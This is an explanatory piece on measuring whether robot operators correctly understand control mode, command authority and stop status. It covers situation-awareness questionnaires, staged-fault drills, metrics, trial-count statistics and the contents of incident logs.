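Robot studies often don't test whether operators understand the override status. Pagliara and colleagues note that teleoperation studies commonly evaluate the system's architecture rather than how operators differ. When an operator manually recovers their bolting robot from a fault, the operator has to use the displayed state to keep the robot from hitting itself. They suggest a study with several operators to measure how much skill affects this.

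The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know in the middle of a task. The experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the display and asks participants what was happening just before the freeze. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) used it with 66 people supervising simulated ground vehicles. The simulation paused five times in each of two tasks, and participants answered questions about what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next.

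To test override status, the questions could be:

- Which control mode was the robot in?
- Which station was in command?
- Would the stop button in your hand have worked?
- Was the robot moving, and was a stop in force?
- What could have made it move next?

The experimenter compares each answer with the robot's log. Every question needs a "don't know" option to distinguish people who are unsure, and will probably check, from those who are confidently wrong and may walk up to the robot.

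In tests with real robots, pausing the robot to question participants can affect their answers. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), participants wore augmented reality headsets. At each of three points, the display turned white, the robot paused, and the participant stopped moving and answered six questions. A participant who can still see a paused robot may report that it was already still before the pause, so testers should block the view of the robot as well as the screen.

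*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a description of the method, recommends freezing at random times so that participants can't prepare. But random freezes rarely fall in the second after a failed stop, when an operator's wrong belief matters most. A tester could schedule some freezes for those moments and hide them among random ones.

Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies indicating that freezing a task to ask questions is not intrusive. The questions may still teach people what to look for. Someone who has just been asked to name the station in command will probably check it before the next freeze, so testers should analyse answers from the first freeze separately. Long questionnaires also give people time to forget. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) asked 31 participants 14 questions at each of two pauses,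 and 14 is probably too many when testing a status that changes within a second.

SAGAT measures what people remember, so it can underrate a display that they would consult when they needed it. Watching what they do avoids this problem, but behavior doesn't always show what they believe. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that a driver who sends a text message while the car needs supervision may be confused about the mode, or may know the mode and text anyway. A confused driver may also do the right thing by chance, or because the interface prompted it. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures. For a robot, testers could record what the operator did, ask what they believed and compare both with the log.

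### Surprise drills and staged faults

Participants in a surprise drill should be doing ordinary work, such as supervising deliveries, when the robot heads towards a foam dummy. Some drills should use a working system, to show how people behave when the display is correct. In others, testers introduce a fault (fault injection).

| Staged fault | How to stage it | What a good display leads the operator to do | Sign of a wrong belief |
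|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped acknowledgment | Discard the robot's replies after it receives "Stop" | Keep clear and use another stop device | Reports that the robot has stopped, without evidence |
| Frozen screen | Hold the last image while the robot's speed changes | Treat the reading as old | Reports the old speed as current |
| Dead pendant | Cut the pendant's connection before the hazard appears | Go straight to another stop device | Presses the pendant's button and waits |
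| Unannounced mode change | Change the mode without a sound or message, leaving the mode label correct | Notice the label before acting | Gives a command that suits the old mode |

Testers should stage the dropped acknowledgment in two versions, one where the robot stops and one where the stop command is also lost. An operator who can't see the robot has the same information in both and should respond the same way. Testers should also test the normal announcement of mode changes, because operators may miss that too.

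The safeguards for training drills apply to these tests too, and nobody should be within the robot's reach. Participants should agree beforehand to a session that may include surprises and learn afterwards which faults the testers staged.

### What to measure

The time from hazard to effective stop should start when the danger becomes visible and end when sensors show that the robot is still and the safety controller is holding the stop. If timing ended at the button press, a pendant that didn't work would still score very well. Testers should also record when the operator pressed the button and when the robot received the command, to show where delays occurred. They should report the slowest times as well as the average, and count separately any trials in which the robot never stopped, because leaving those out would make the worst display look faster.

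For each question, the share of wrong beliefs is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of times the question was asked. A single average across all questions could hide that every operator knew the mode but none knew who was in command.

Wrong-mode actions are inputs that would have been correct in another mode. Testers should divide the number of these actions by the number of opportunities for them, since people have few opportunities to make this mistake when a robot never changes mode.

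The most important measure is probably the share of failed stops that the operator believed had worked. If 10 out of 200 stops fail and the operator believes that 4 of those 10 worked, the share is 40%. Dividing by all 200 stops would give only 2%, which hides how often the display misled people when they depended on it. Testers should also count successful stops that the operator thought had failed, because people will lose trust in a display that causes many false alarms.

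### How many trials are enough

If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 trials, this is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

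| Independent trials without a failure | Highest true failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In a fleet whose operators make 2,000 stops a year, a 4.9% failure rate could mean 98 misunderstandings, which is far too many. If the true rate were 1%, a 60-trial test would have only a 45% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure in 60 trials raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

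The trials also have to be independent, and repeated trials with the same person are not. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) compared two ways of controlling a laboratory robot remotely after simulated faults, in 86 trials with six people. That study was not about wrong beliefs, but suppose one of the same size looked for them and found none. If all 86 trials were independent, the upper limit on the rate of wrong beliefs would be 3.4%. If each person either always or never misunderstood the display, there would be only six independent results, and the limit would be 39%. The actual limit would probably be between the two. People are also on guard after the first staged fault, so 60 real surprises require about 60 people.

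Comparing two displays can take even more participants. A study needs about 200 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% in the share of people with wrong beliefs. Small groups are enough only when the difference is very large, like the one Fernandez and colleagues found after a single demonstration of their robot's turn signal.

Designers can make rare failures easier to study by separating the machine's part from the person's. A robot can run through 2,995 automated stops in about 50 hours at one a minute. If the station confirms them all correctly, the rate of unconfirmed or wrongly confirmed stops is probably below 0.1%. Testers can then stage that fault for 60 people. If none of them is misled, the combined rate is at most

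0.001 × 0.049 ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000 stops. The confidence in this combined figure is at least 90%, not 95%, because either limit could be wrong. It also covers only the faults that testers staged, and assumes that the automated stops and the participants resemble those in real use. Model checking and STPA are still needed to find faults nobody thought to stage, and logs from robots in service can reveal faults that all these methods missed.

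### How tests differ from emergencies

People in a robot experiment expect something to happen, which probably makes them react faster and distrust the display more than an operator would in the sixth hour of a quiet shift. Running long sessions and ending many of them without a fault help reduce this difference. An employer can also run unannounced drills, provided that staff have agreed to the programme and a real emergency can't be mistaken for a drill.

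Participants in a simulator know that nobody is in danger, so they may stay calmer than they would in an emergency, but they may also try less hard. Their reaction times could therefore be faster or slower than in a real emergency, which makes them less trustworthy than the simulator's evidence about what people misunderstood. A participant who thinks "Stop sent" means "Stopped" while calm is unlikely to interpret it correctly when afraid.

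Trained staff and bystanders need separate tests. Staff should take the test weeks after training, because a same-day test mainly shows what they remember from a few hours earlier. Bystanders should get no instructions. A tester could ask people who have never seen the robot to stop it, or ask whether they would reach under it while it waits. A restaurant robot should pass the bystander test even if all the staff pass theirs.

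### What incident logs should record

Many robots already log commands and faults, but investigators also need to know what the operator could see. If a log contains only "Stop received, 14:03:08", nobody can later discover that the screen had been showing "Stopped" since 14:03:05. For at least a minute before and after every stop, the robot and the station should record:

- measured speed, motor power, and whether a stop was in force and why
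- the control mode, the station in command, and what caused each change
- each press of a stop button, with its number and the times at which the station sent it and the robot received, accepted and completed it
- which stop devices were live, and any missed heartbeats
- the words, lights and sounds the operator received, with the age of the data behind them
- the software version and settings, including timeouts

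The record of the display should come from the screen itself where possible, because a log of what the program sent to the screen will not show that the screen froze. The robot and the station should each keep a log, because a broken link would prevent either from recording the other's events. Their clocks must agree closely enough to establish the order of events that occur a fraction of a second apart. The robot's logger must also have power after an emergency stop.

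Operators' confusion can show up in logs even when nobody gets hurt. Repeated presses of the stop button after the robot has stopped suggest that the operator couldn't tell the stop had worked. Joystick movements at a station that doesn't have control suggest that its user thought it did. An operator who doesn't try another device after a stop fails may have believed a false confirmation, or may have had no other device within reach. A maker that counts these patterns across a fleet can find a misleading display long before a test with 60 participants would.

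Soon after an incident, investigators should ask the operator which mode they thought the robot was in, who they thought was in command and whether they thought the stop had worked, because a log can't record what someone believed. They should write down the answers before showing the operator the log, since people who have seen what really happened may find it hard to remember what they thought at the time.
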